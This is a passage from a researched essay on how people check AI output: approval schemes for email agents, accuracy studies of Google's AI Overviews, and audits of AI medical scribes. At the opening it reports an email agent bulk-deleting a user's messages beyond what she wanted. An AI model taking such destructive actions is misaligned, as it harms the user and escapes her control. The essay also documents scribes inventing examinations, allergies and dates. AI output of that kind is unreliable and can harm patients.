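Archiving is easy to reverse because the message stays in the mailbox. Deleting can be reversed while the service keeps the message in a bin. The commands in Yue's screenshot used the word "trash", so she may have been able to recover some or all of her messages. Sending can't be undone once the message has left, and usually the most anyone can do is apologize to the recipient.

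A reversible mistake is harmless only if somebody notices it in time. Yue noticed within minutes because her agent was deleting mail in bulk while she watched. If it had quietly archived one message from her accountant, she could have restored it with a click, but she might not have noticed it was gone until her tax was due. Good messages get lost in the junk folder in the same way, even though nearly every message there is recoverable for a while.

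Designers can limit what an agent does in several ways, which make very different demands on the person.

| Arrangement | What the person has to do | What happens if she does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| The agent drafts and she sends | Read each draft before sending it | Nothing goes out |
| The agent sends after a delay | Spot a bad message before the delay ends | The message goes out |
| Deleted mail goes to a bin | Notice what is missing before the bin empties | The deletion becomes permanent |
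| She approves each action | Judge every request as it arrives | The work stops |

Drafting is the safest choice for mail that matters, because if she isn't paying attention, the only result is a late reply. It also takes the most work, and a fluent draft is easy to approve quickly, as doctors can do with a scribe's note or a prepared reply to a patient.

Delayed sending works better for emails people write themselves than for emails an agent writes. Someone who has just written an angry email may regret it within 30 seconds and cancel it. If an agent writes the email while she is at lunch, she doesn't know there is anything to cancel. A delay of several hours, with a list of waiting messages, would give her a real chance to stop it, but would be too long for a message telling a colleague that a meeting has moved to this afternoon.

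The bin requires no effort in advance and is a very good remedy for a disaster like Yue's, but a poor one for single mistakes. A service could improve it by sending the user a weekly list of deleted messages from people she has written to before, which would be far shorter than the full contents of the bin.

A rule that Yue approve each action would have prevented the deletions if the software had enforced it and she had read the requests. But approving 3,000 deletions at five seconds each would take more than four hours, and she would probably soon stop reading, as most testers of Anthropic's coding agent seem to have done. Approving messages in batches of 200 would save time, but each batch would be a long list of mostly rubbish, much like a junk folder.

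A limit on how many messages an agent can delete would require less of Yue. Tom's Hardware mentions readers who suggested restricting how much damage the agent could do. If the mail service had let an agent move no more than 20 messages a day to the bin without approval, Yue would have lost 20 messages instead of more than 200, and she would not have had to rush to her Mac mini.

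## Search: checking an answer you do not already know

A person who asks a search engine when a museum opened usually doesn't know the date, so she can't check the answer from memory as she could recognise a friend's name in a junk folder. Yet she is usually the only person who sees the answer before she acts on it.

### Engineers, raters and users

Google's engineers evaluate every proposed change to the search engine, partly using paid raters. A Google help page describes these raters as third parties all over the world, trained on its guidelines. In a typical test, according to Google's account of the guidelines, a rater compares results from the current and proposed versions of the search engine and judges whether the pages in each set are a helpful match for the query. Search Engine Roundtable's *Video On Google Search Quality Evaluators/Raters* transcribes a video in which Google reports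 nearly 63,000 tests with raters in a single year and 380,000 other quality tests.

A rater who finds a bad result can't remove it, so other people may still see it. Google combines the scores from many raters and many searches to see which version does better, and one rating doesn't directly affect where a page appears. Hobo Web, a site about search marketing, reports that, according to a US antitrust ruling, the scores also help train Google's ranking models. Raters therefore influence later results, but only as auditors of the whole system.

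Engineers also learn from what users do. A click used to be a fair sign that a result was useful, but a user who reads a written answer may leave satisfied without clicking, which engineers call good abandonment. *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (2026) describes a measure designed to predict when this has happened. In one experiment, clicks improved but predicted good abandonment declined, so a change that had looked like a clear gain was a trade-off. Such measures can't easily detect false answers, because a user who believes the wrong opening year leaves just as satisfied as one who got the right year.

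Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, according to The Indian Express' *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?*. Even if each of those 63,000 rater tests had covered 1,000 searches, raters would have seen about one search in 80,000.

### From a list of links to a written answer

A traditional search engine returns a ranked list of pages, and the user decides which to open and which to believe. The list helps her decide because it shows who published each page and can show that two pages disagree.

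Google now puts a written summary, called an AI Overview, above the links on many result pages. *Answer Bubbles* (2026), an audit of five systems, describes how such summaries select, combine and cite sources for the user. One overview gave 1987 as the year the Bob Marley Museum opened, but the correct year was 1986. It cited a Facebook post, a travel blog and a Wikipedia page with conflicting information. The overview showed only one year, though a user who opened those pages might have noticed the conflict. Instead of choosing among sources herself, the user had to check a choice the software had already made.

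Google's AI Overviews often cite credible sources. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) scored websites for credibility from 0 to 1. Sites cited in overviews averaged 0.73, compared with 0.61 for all links in the first-page results, although the top three links scored slightly higher than the overviews' sources. They also found that the quality of the sources was only weakly related to how faithfully the overviews reported them.

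Xu and colleagues ran trending searches on Google, which showed overviews for 65% of those that began with a question word, such as "how" or "is", and for fewer than 10% of the others. People who type a whole question may well know less about the subject, so the users who see the most overviews could be the least able to judge them.

### What a searcher can judge

Bainbridge doubted that operators could check a computer that did the job better than they did. Searchers have trouble checking an answer simply because they don't already know it.

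For some questions this hardly matters. If she has forgotten the title of a film, she will probably recognise it when she sees it. But if she asks what year an unfamiliar museum opened, 1986 and 1987 will seem equally plausible. She can judge whether the answer is clear, addresses her question and includes links, but a wrong answer can meet all three criteria.

Links are a particularly misleading sign that an answer can be trusted. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed search answers to 4,927 American adults and asked how much they trusted the answers. Participants trusted the same information less when it appeared as an AI answer than when it appeared as ordinary search results. Adding reference links raised their trust in AI answers, and the researchers' broken or invented links raised it as much as valid ones did.

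### How often the answers are wrong

Oumi, an AI start-up, tested Google's AI Overviews for the New York Times. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that Oumi ran 4,326 searches in October 2025 and repeated them in February 2026, after Google had upgraded the language model behind the overviews. The questions came from SimpleQA, a set of factual questions written to test AI models. The share of correct answers rose from 85% to 91%. Among the correct answers, however, the share that the linked pages didn't fully support rose from 37% to 56%.

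So answers became more accurate but harder to check. The share of all answers that were both correct and fully supported by the linked pages fell from about 54% in October to about 40% in February.

Links that didn't fully support an answer also became a weaker sign that the answer was wrong. At most about 32% of answers without full support were wrong in October, compared with at most about 15% in February, because so many correct answers also lacked full support. A user who rejected every such answer in February would have rejected more than five correct ones for each wrong one.

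Google replied that the study had "serious holes". It said that SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't reflect what people search for. The second point is fair, because SimpleQA includes only questions that at least one AI model had already got wrong. Oumi also used its own AI model to judge the answers, and that model can make mistakes. The Decoder adds that the study didn't test whether people would have found better answers through ordinary links.

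The Indian Express repeats an estimate that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers every hour. The estimate seems to assume that every search produces an overview. Only 13.7% of searches in Xu and colleagues' sample produced one, which would reduce the figure to about 7 million an hour, or fewer if everyday questions are easier than SimpleQA's.

Xu and colleagues used more realistic queries, running 55,393 searches that were trending on Google over 40 days in March and April 2026. They collected 7,583 overviews, split them into 98,020 separate claims and had a language model compare each claim with the text of the cited pages. The model judged 11.0% of the claims unsupported. The cited pages didn't mention 7.0% of the claims, contradicted 2.7% and conflicted with one another on 1.4%.

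This measures whether the sources support a claim, and an unsupported claim can still be true. As with medical notes, the result depends on whether you count individual claims or whole documents. Sources supported 89% of claims, but only 42% of overviews had support for every claim.

The 11% figure is probably too high. Two people rechecked 100 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 98, so the model seems reliable. But it couldn't read cited pages on social media. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts also counted as unsupported when the cited page had changed before the researchers copied it. Health did best of the 19 topics, with support for 94.8% of claims. Google has said that overviews generally don't hallucinate the way other language-model products might, because they draw on web pages.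 These results suggest that drawing on web pages helps but leaves many errors.

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, examined how AI assistants answer questions about the news. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries judged more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They checked for inaccuracies, poor sourcing, missing context and opinion presented as fact, and found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers. About a fifth of all answers had major problems with accuracy, such as invented or outdated information.

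Sourcing was the most common problem. The EBU and BBC's full report found significant sourcing problems in 31% of all answers. The rate was 72% for Gemini and below 25% for each of the other assistants. The judges worked for news organisations, which have an interest in how AI companies use their work, but they knew the stories well enough to spot errors that most readers would miss. The News International's *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds* says Reuters asked the companies for comment but reports no reply.

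The assistants may be improving. In a BBC study from February 2025, 51% of answers to questions about BBC news had significant problems. ASIS International compares this with 37% in the new study. The 37% presumably covers only the BBC's part of that study, since the overall figure was 45%.

### Whether people open the sources

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* used March 2025 browsing records from 900 American adults who had agreed to be tracked. Of their 68,879 Google searches, 12,593 produced an AI summary. People clicked on a source cited in the summary in only 1% of visits to those pages. They clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits when there was a summary and in 15% when there wasn't. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits with a summary, compared with 16% without one.

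Pew repeated the searches in April to find out which ones produced summaries, so some people may have seen something different in March. It also counted only the first three links in each summary. The questions that produce summaries may differ from those that don't, so the comparison can't show that the summaries stopped people from clicking. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), which reports the same click rates, also makes this last point.

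A randomised experiment has since provided better evidence about cause. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, used a browser extension that removed AI Overviews for some people and left them in place for others. They report in ProMarket that when an overview appeared, clicks on ordinary results fell by 39.8% and searches that ended without a click rose by 34.5%. According to PPC Land, the experiment involved 1,065 people, and the overviews didn't improve their experience of searching.

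People who don't open a source may still have checked the answer, but an overview at the top of the search results removes a check that people used to make without trying. With a list of links, people usually have to open a page to get the answer, so they see the source even if they don't mean to verify anything. When the overview gives them the answer, opening the source is extra work that helps only if the answer is wrong or incomplete.

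People who use chatbots don't open many sources either. In the user study in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), people hovered over and clicked on references most often with ChatGPT, about 22% and 12% of the time respectively. Most satisfaction scores were above 4, even for systems with less accurate references.

### Experiments in which the answer is wrong

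Click records can't show how many false answers people believed. To find that out, researchers have to know which answers were false.

In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues asked 90 people to choose between pairs of cars for a delivery business. The better car was the one with more cargo space for its length. Some used an ordinary search engine and others used a tool built on GPT-3.5, a language model now long out of date.

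On four routine comparisons, people using the language model and people using ordinary search both chose correctly more than 90% of the time. Those using the model took about 1.6 minutes per task, compared with 3.4 for those using search. The fifth comparison included a Toyota 4Runner because the model tended to give its cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down. On that comparison, people using search chose correctly 93% of the time, but those using the model only 47% of the time.

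Of the 51 people using the model, 27 chose the wrong car, always based on the answer they had received. Nobody who saw a wrong figure asked about it again, even though it made a large car look strangely small inside, so their catch rate was zero. The people who got the comparison right had worded their queries in ways that produced correct answers. Later models no doubt make this mistake less often, but people wouldn't necessarily notice it any faster.

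A second experiment, with 120 people and an older model, tested a tool that marked a figure in red as a warning if the model had given it a probability of 50% or less. On the difficult comparison, 26% of people chose correctly without marking and 53% with the red marking. In a third group, which also saw likely figures marked in green, 58% chose correctly.

The marking worked mainly by making people ask again. Among people whose first query asked for the whole comparison, 15 of 31 with marking asked a useful follow-up question when the answer was wrong, and 5 of 24 did so when it was right. Without marking, 2 of 19 followed up in either case. The marking therefore raised the catch rate much more than the number of needless checks.

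However, the experiment's design favored the marking. The researchers chose a mistake on which the model had low confidence, and they arranged for later queries to return the right figures. Marking can't help with a mistake that the model makes with high confidence, and an unmarked mistake may even look safer than it would if nothing were marked.

Li and Aral's results seem less encouraging, because marking an answer made people trust it less, whether the marking showed that the model was confident or unsure. But they measured how people rated answers, while Spatharioti and colleagues measured what people did next. A coloured figure could make someone trust the whole answer less and still show her what to check.

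An explanation written by the model may do more harm than good. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared three ways to help people check information that an AI system had extracted from documents: the full source text, a retrieved passage, and an explanation from a language model. The explanations let people decide quickly but made them less likely to detect errors. Unlike a retrieved passage, which contains some of the evidence, an explanation is more fluent text that the reader has to judge.

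People can also check an answer and still be wrong. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that answered three correctly and three incorrectly. Participants could search the web or use another chatbot, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Some always checked and others never did, and whether they checked depended more on their existing attitudes than on the chatbot's answer. Only 1% of their visits to pages other than AI tools were to links the chatbot supplied.

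People who consulted a second AI tool tended to give more accurate answers, but people who used ordinary web search didn't. Web search may still be useful for checking, because the researchers deliberately had the chatbot give the most common misleading answer in search results, so people who searched could easily find a page that seemed to confirm it. Participants also chose their own methods, so those who consulted a second AI tool may have been better at the task anyway.

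### Checking one answer

One overview that Xu and colleagues collected described Artemis II, which launched in April 2026, as a crewed mission that orbits the Moon. Suppose a teacher preparing a lesson reads this and decides to check it.

She opens a cited page and sees that it is about the right mission, not Artemis I, the 2022 flight without a crew. She searches the page for "orbit", reads the text around it, and learns that the spacecraft was to loop around the Moon without going into orbit. If she had stopped when she found "orbit" and "Moon" in the same sentence, she might have thought the page confirmed the overview. Finding the error takes her about a minute.

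Even if the page had agreed with the overview, she would have needed a second source, because the page could be wrong. In *Google's AI search is producing millions of wrong answers every day*, Sims describes a BBC journalist who published false information in a blog post and found Google repeating it the next day. Checking Google's answer against the blog post would not have revealed the error, because the two matched.

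Each step catches a different kind of error. The times are rough estimates for someone used to searching.

| Step | Time | Error it catches | Real case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the cited page | 10 seconds | A broken link or a page about something else | Sims reports linked pages with no relevant information |
| Find the sentence | 20 seconds | A claim that the page doesn't contain | Xu and colleagues found an overview naming a ticket seller that none of its sources mentioned |
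| Compare its qualifications | 30 seconds | A changed place, date or condition | The Decoder describes an overview that cited the right tourism site but named the wrong river |
| Find a second, independent source | 90 seconds | A mistake in the first source | The journalist's blog post |

The second step can take much longer than 20 seconds. Overviews in Xu and colleagues' sample cited a median of eight pages, and opening and searching all eight at 30 seconds each would take four minutes. If none of them contains the claim, the teacher should look for another source, because the claim may still be true. Oumi found that many correct answers lack full support.

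That source has to be independent. Two news sites that copied the same press release count as one source, as do two AI summaries that draw on the same page. For Artemis II, the teacher could go to NASA's description of the flight. If the cited page was NASA's, she could look for a report by someone who followed the mission.

### When it isn't worth checking

Most searches aren't worth this much work. All four steps take two and a half minutes. If 9% of answers are wrong, as in Oumi's second test, someone who checked every answer and caught every error would spend about 28 minutes for each error she found. By the cost formula, checking is worthwhile only if avoiding a wrong answer is worth more than that to her. Most people settling an argument about when a museum opened have much less at stake. If everyday answers are wrong only 3% of the time, the time spent per error rises to 83 minutes,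 and even fewer searches are worth checking.

This is a good argument against checking everything, but it depends on what the person does with the answer. The same opening year matters more to someone printing 5,000 guidebooks, and a museum's opening hours matter more to someone about to drive for two hours than to someone who lives next door. The best time to check is therefore just before doing something expensive or hard to undo, even if the question seemed trivial at first. Someone who asks whether two medicines are safe together should check straight away, preferably with a pharmacist. Health claims were the best supported in Xu and colleagues' study, but about one in 19 still lacked support.

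The argument also assumes that people know roughly how often the answers are wrong. A user who never checks can't learn this from experience, because most wrong answers have no visible consequences. She could check one answer in 20, chosen regardless of how convincing it looks, to get some idea of the error rate for the kinds of question she usually asks.

The argument works for a single user but not for the company. Suppose 100,000 people read the same wrong answer and each loses ten minutes. None of them had a good reason to spend two and a half minutes checking it, but together they lose nearly 17,000 hours. One person at Google could have prevented the loss with a single check, if anyone had known which answer to check. Google's overviews carry a warning that AI responses may include mistakes, which leaves the checking to users. But in June 2026 a German court held the company responsible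 for false answers, according to *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers* (Bonk, 2026).

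## Medical records: signing notes and replies that a machine drafted

Unlike someone reading a search engine's answer, a doctor checking an AI scribe's draft can draw on her memory of the consultation. How much this helps depends on how soon she reads the draft and whether she has anything else to compare it with. The next clinician to open the record usually has only the note.

### From speech to signature

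Suppose a doctor tells a patient to take up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day. An AI scribe transcribes the doctor's words, and a language model condenses the transcript into a draft note. The doctor reads the draft, corrects anything she thinks is wrong and signs it. A pharmacist, a hospital doctor or the patient may then act on it.

Errors can enter at either step. In their audit of scribes, Fox and colleagues found a note that gave this dose as "500mg up to four times daily", half of what the doctor had said. The transcript had the right dose, so comparing the two would have exposed the mistake. Another note replaced Cetraben, a skin moisturiser, with cetirizine, an antihistamine with a similar name. If the software misheard the word, the transcript would contain the wrong name too, and a doctor who checked the draft against it would think the draft was right.

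| What she compares the draft with | An error she could find | An error she could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Her memory | An examination she never did | A detail she has forgotten |
| The scribe's transcript | A dose that changed between transcript and note | A drug name the software misheard |
| A sound recording | A misheard drug name | A missing limp that she saw but didn't mention aloud |
| Nothing | Two statements that contradict each other | An invention that fits the rest of the note |

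The more thorough ways to check a drafted note take a long time. At 150 spoken words a minute, a ten-minute consultation produces a 1,500-word transcript, which takes about six minutes to read. Playing back a recording takes ten minutes, and some organisations, such as Kaiser Permanente, don't keep one. So most doctors probably rely on memory, which is good straight after the appointment but much worse at the end of a day with 20 patients.

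Once a doctor has signed a drafted note, later readers can't check it against her memory of the consultation. If she only spoke to the patient by telephone, she should easily notice that the draft wrongly describes a physical examination. A colleague reading the note a month later could notice the error only if the note also mentions that the consultation took place by telephone.

An error can also get into the record after someone has noticed it. *AI Is Already Writing in NHS Records. Who Pays When It’s Wrong?*, an online essay, describes a healthy London man in his twenties who was invited to diabetic eye screening in 2025. Software called Annie had written a summary for his record that included type 2 diabetes, probable angina and a list of medicines, though he had gone to hospital with tonsillitis. According to an NHS representative, the person checking the summary had spotted problems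 but got distracted and saved the original version instead of the corrected one. A nurse questioned the entry when she saw him for a blood test.

### An audit of 565 notes

Fox and colleagues ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, which they call A, B and C. None involved a real patient. In 57 of them, British GPs spoke to actors, and another 45 were simulated American appointments. The researchers wrote the other 40 themselves and planted details that scribes tend to mishandle in 30 of those. Scribe A wrote two notes for each consultation and the others wrote one, except that one consultation produced a note from only one product, so there were 565 notes in total.

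The researchers used AI models to find the errors. One model went through every note 12 times and proposed 13,678 possible errors, of which it rated 5,898 important enough to pursue. Two models from different companies then compared each of these with the transcript and tried to refute it, and a third model decided when they disagreed, which left 618 findings.

Of the 565 notes, 177 (31.3%, 95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%) contained at least one of these findings. The planted details don't explain this high rate, because leaving out everything the researchers wrote would have raised it. The rate was 43.4% for the British consultations with actors and 18.3% for the scripts with planted details.

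The largest group of findings concerned allergies and medicines. In one consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, but the note recorded an allergy to aspirin. A doctor who believed this might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack. Other notes recorded plans as already carried out, such as a heart tracing that the patient still had to book.

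Two of the scribes recorded physical examinations in their notes on telephone consultations. In one call, the doctor said that she would normally examine the patient at this point but couldn't, and the note still had an examination section describing the rash. Fox and colleagues found invented examinations in ten consultations, but they can't give a rate because they don't know how many of the other consultations were by telephone.

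Some of the errors might not occur in a clinic. The scribes had no access to a patient record, so they often invented a patient's name if it was inaudible or their sex if nobody mentioned it. One patient became "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy. The scribes also turned words like "yesterday" into calendar dates, which a scribe in a clinic could do correctly because it would have the appointment date. If invented identities and dates aren't counted, the share of notes with an error falls to 24.8%. The share could be different for scribes with access to records, since a record might fail to prevent some of these errors or introduce new ones.

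Two doctors checked small samples of the findings without knowing the models' verdicts. One, an author of the study, upheld 20 of 21, and the other, who had no part in it, upheld all 12 she saw. But they also judged all 13 rejected candidates they saw to be real errors. The models may have been very strict, or doctors may tend to agree when someone shows them a possible error.

The lead author, Sebastian Fox, works at Composo, which builds tools for evaluating AI, so he has a commercial interest in evidence that scribes need evaluating. He and his colleagues say they used none of Composo's products to measure the errors, and they have published their prompts and findings. The audit also examined drafts only before doctors signed them, so it shows which errors doctors would have to catch but not how many they would catch.

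### The same notes under a stricter or looser standard

Fox and colleagues also tested how much their result depended on the models' instructions. They compared one model's verdicts under two instructions, using 115 of the notes, with 1,295 candidate errors. Under the strict instruction, the model had to reject a candidate if there was any defensible reason to do so. Under the lenient one, it had to judge whether a reasonable reviewer would want the passage corrected before it entered the record, even if the problem was minor.

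Given the same notes and transcripts, the same model upheld 9.3% of the candidates under the strict instruction and 79.0% under the lenient one. The share of notes with at least one error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%, so the headline for the same scribes could have been "one note in three" or "nearly every note", depending on the instruction.

The choice of model mattered too. A model from another company, working under the same strict instruction, found errors in 54.8% of the notes.

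Neither standard is the correct one. For example, the strict panel upheld 4.3% of complaints about text under the wrong heading, while the lenient reviewer upheld 88.5%. A doctor might reasonably leave a symptom under "social history" if every reader will see it there, or move it because a colleague in a hurry may read only one part of the note.

A vendor's error rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the instructions its reviewers followed. The same is true of a doctor's catch rate. Suppose a draft contains one dangerous mistake and eight small ones, and the doctor corrects only the dangerous one. An auditor who counts only dangerous mistakes would put her catch rate at 100%, while one who counts every mistake would put it at 11%.

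It is difficult to tell careless reviewers from tolerant ones. Fox and colleagues cite a 2026 study, written by employees of a scribe vendor, in which clinicians found errors in 6.2% of AI-drafted notes and an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the same notes. The clinicians may have missed most of the errors, or they may have seen them and thought them too small to count.

### Notes that people write

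An error rate for scribes also needs a comparison with notes that people write. The best direct comparison so far is a 2026 study by Reddy and colleagues, which Fox and colleagues summarise. Eleven scribes and 18 human note-takers documented the same five standardised primary-care cases, and 30 raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them. The human notes scored higher on every aspect of quality.

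Those scores measure overall quality, so they don't show which notes had more errors. The raters used a modified version of a common scale, and an earlier study of the original found almost no agreement between raters scoring the same emergency department notes. Five cases are also too few to cover the range of ordinary practice.

*Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues, 2026) cites a blinded comparison of 100 hospital discharge summaries. Reviewers thought the summaries drafted by a language model were as good overall as those written by physicians, but they found more errors in them, mostly omissions, and considered the errors potentially more harmful.

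Clinicians also leave out a great deal when they write their own notes. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, a companion to the audit, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) used AI models to compare 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections with the transcripts. All 98 had at least one material discrepancy, and the average was about 11 per note in one collection and about 7 in the other. Missing facts were the most common problem in the collection for which the researchers give a breakdown. These figures can't be compared with the 31.3% because the researchers used a different standard.

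*Ambient AI in Primary Care*, a 2025 survey of 1,003 British GPs, found that 55% of the 141 who used AI scribes rated the scribes' notes as better than their standard ones. These GPs had chosen to use a scribe, so they may have been more inclined to like the notes than their colleagues would be. They may also have preferred notes that were clearer but not more accurate.

### Approved scribes in Ontario

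Ontario tested AI scribes before recommending them to its doctors. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reports that evaluators found inaccuracies in notes from most of the 20 vendors the province later approved. The inaccuracies included wrong, invented and missing information.

According to Ars Technica's *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026), the audit tested 20 products on two simulated conversations, and all of them had some problem with accuracy. Nine invented information or suggested treatments that nobody had discussed, according to Tech Newsday's *AI healthcare tools fabricate and miss critical patient information, Ontario auditors find* (2026).

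If each scribe wrote one note per conversation and the errors were independent, inventions by nine of the 20 products would correspond to inventions in roughly one note in four. This figure is very rough, because all the products were tested on the same two conversations and one confusing remark could have caused errors in several products' notes. It also can't be compared with the rate in Fox and colleagues' audit, because the Ontario evaluators used their own definition of an error.

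Stephen Crawford, the responsible minister, replied that the errors had occurred in testing, not in appointments (Canadian HR Reporter, *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*). He was right that the test harmed no patients, but a test is useful only if it predicts what will happen in appointments, and the province approved the products after seeing the errors. A better objection is that the results are old. The testing took place before the province recommended the scribes in 2024 (Canadian Healthcare Technology, 2026), and vendors have probably changed their software since then.

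The same article reports that when Shelley Spence, the auditor general, found that her own doctor was using a scribe, she alerted the doctor to the possible shortcomings. Few patients know enough to do this.

### Patients who find the errors

Healthwatch England, the national patient watchdog, investigated AI scribes because patients had complained about errors in their records. Its report, *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026), combines a poll of 4,039 adults with 44 accounts that people chose to submit. Several of these people had noticed errors that a health professional had missed. One patient, who worked in healthcare, found a wrong diagnosis in a summary and said staff called it a typo.

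*AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes other cases. A test result read "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a certain kind of nerve damage, but the scribe dropped the first word and the patient was wrongly told they had the condition. Another scribe recorded that a doctor had told a patient to keep taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed. A third left out a consultant's instruction to get a repeat prescription for migraine medicine.

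Like the Australian doctors' stories, these accounts can't show how often scribes make mistakes. Healthwatch England itself says it is unclear whether scribes make more or fewer errors than clinicians.

They do show that patients can be useful reviewers. A patient knows which medicines she takes and remembers the consultation, so she would know that nobody had mentioned Prozac. She is much less able to judge a test result. If she doesn't know what demyelination is, she can't tell that a word is missing and has no reason to doubt the letter.

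Patients also have to know that there is something to check. Of the 2,795 people in the poll who had an appointment in the past year, nearly 90% weren't aware of a scribe being used. Most of those appointments may not have involved one, but some of the people who wrote in found out only afterwards that their doctor had used one.

In the same poll, 69% said they would be more comfortable with scribes if the professional made a clear commitment to check the notes. That commitment should reassure patients only as far as the check is thorough, and doctors' own accounts suggest that these checks are often incomplete.

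### How much clinicians say they check

Stoiacovici and colleagues surveyed 126 doctors, nurses and public health specialists at a hospital in Timișoara, Romania, in early 2026. Fifty-six of them used generative AI for clinical documents at least once a week. Most used ChatGPT rather than a scribe, to write letters and discharge summaries, but like scribe users they had to check a fluent draft before it entered the record.

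These users said they verified an average of 70.3% of outputs line by line. Thirty-six of the 56 (64.3%) had come across at least one error that could have affected a patient's diagnosis, treatment, follow-up or safety if it had entered the record uncorrected.

Suppose a user reads 70% of documents line by line, catching 60% of the errors in those and none in the rest. If errors were spread evenly across the documents, she would catch 42% of them overall. Her catch rate would be higher if she chose the riskiest documents for close reading, as many users may do. A translated appointment letter doesn't need the same care as a list of medicines. The survey didn't ask which outputs people skipped or what they did with them.

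Users who trusted the output more tended to check less of it. The correlation was modest (−0.31, 95% confidence interval −0.53 to −0.06), and it doesn't show which came first. Trust may make people check less, but people who rarely check also find few errors and so have little reason to lose trust.

Users who had encountered a serious error said they checked 74.1% of outputs, compared with 63.5% for other users. Stoiacovici and colleagues consider this consistent with people becoming more careful after a failure. But we would also expect this difference if seeing an error had no effect on how much people check, because those who check more will find more errors.

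Almost three-quarters of the users said they were concerned about factual errors, and their average trust in the accuracy of AI text was only 44 on a scale from 0 to 100. Yet they reported leaving about 30% of the drafts without a full check. The true share may be larger, because people tend to overstate their own diligence.

Clinicians' reports of errors have a similar limit, because a GP who signs every draft unread would see no errors to report. In *Ambient AI in Primary Care*, 32% of the GPs who used scribes said errors occurred often or always, and most of the errors were minor.

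### What a note leaves out

Omissions are harder for a doctor to spot than invented details. She can read about an invented examination in the note and ask herself whether it happened. But to notice that the note lacks the instruction to come back if the pain gets worse, she has to remember giving the instruction and then realise that she hasn't read it. A short, well-organised note can make this harder because it looks complete.

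Some omissions are also deliberate, because a note is meant to be more selective than a transcript. The doctor has to notice that a fact is missing and then decide whether it matters. This may explain why the strict panel in Fox and colleagues' audit upheld 24.6% of candidate inventions but only 6.1% of candidate omissions. Omissions made up 23.1% of its findings, compared with 54% to 86% of all errors in earlier audits by human reviewers.

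The results are closer when researchers count notes instead of errors. Fox and colleagues found an omission in 15.4% of notes. In a pilot by Taylor and colleagues (2026), physicians reviewed 356 AI-drafted notes from their own real appointments and reported accidental omissions in 18% of them. That figure includes only the omissions the physicians noticed.

Several studies have measured how many omissions people catch, and the companion paper by Fox and colleagues collects their results.

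| Who was checking | What they could use | Share of omissions caught |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians in a review study | The source document alongside | 50.4% |
| Physicians in a planted-error study | Not stated in the summary | About a quarter to a third |
| Twelve radiologists | Clues within the report itself | 42% to 92%, with an average of 61.8% |

The radiologists had the easiest task because they were looking for missing words, and a sentence with a missing word often reads oddly. The clinicians with the source document had the best conditions a doctor could hope for, and Fox and colleagues treat their result as an optimistic upper limit, but these clinicians still missed about half of the omissions.

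At the rate in the audit, a doctor who signs 20 notes a day would get about three with an omission. If she caught half of them, she would still sign one or two incomplete notes a day, and if she caught a quarter, more than two. These estimates are rough because they combine results from different studies with different standards.

People may be no worse at finding omissions than at finding other errors. In the planted-error study, physicians caught roughly the same share of both. This may be because doctors know what a note should contain, so they notice a missing allergy section, while a plausible invention looks like any other sentence. AI checkers, however, did much worse on omissions than on inventions.

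Repetition can hide an omission. After correcting the clinicians' notes, Fox and colleagues found that 32% of the facts they examined appeared in more than one place. A doctor's conclusion might mention a swollen wrist that is missing from the examination section. Someone reading the whole note would learn about the swelling and might not notice the gap, but a specialist who read only the examination section would think the wrist was normal. Fox and colleagues found no published figures on how often people catch this kind of omission.

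Comparing the note with the transcript won't reveal some omissions, because nobody said the missing fact aloud. A patient might hold up a box of tablets and say "these ones, twice a day". The audit by Fox and colleagues cites a simulated study of medication histories in which giving scribes video as well as sound removed almost all omissions. With a sound-only scribe, the doctor has to name the tablets aloud or add them to the note herself.

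### Replies that take longer to check than to write

Some American health systems also use language models to draft replies to patients' messages. The clinician sees the patient's message with a draft below it and can edit the draft or write a reply from scratch. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies of such drafts.

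Clinicians didn't use most of the replies that a machine drafted for them. In one health system they used 12% of 21,323 drafts, and in another they used an average of 20%. In a third study, use rose from 17.5% to 35.8% in a later period that also included nurses. Only 2.6% of the drafts in that study went out with little or no editing.

These clinicians clearly didn't approve everything by reflex, unlike most of the testers who reviewed a coding agent's commands for Anthropic. A clinician who ignores a draft still has to answer the patient, so she has less to gain from clicking without reading. She can also often see at a glance that a draft is useless. The usage figures don't measure how well clinicians check the drafts they use.

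The drafts need checking. The review describes a study by Chen and colleagues in which oncologists judged that about 7% of drafted replies to 100 invented patient messages posed a risk of severe harm or death. A doctor can quickly see whether a draft answers the patient's message, because the message is on the screen. But to judge whether the advice is safe, she may have to look up a test result in the patient's record, as she would if she were writing the reply herself.

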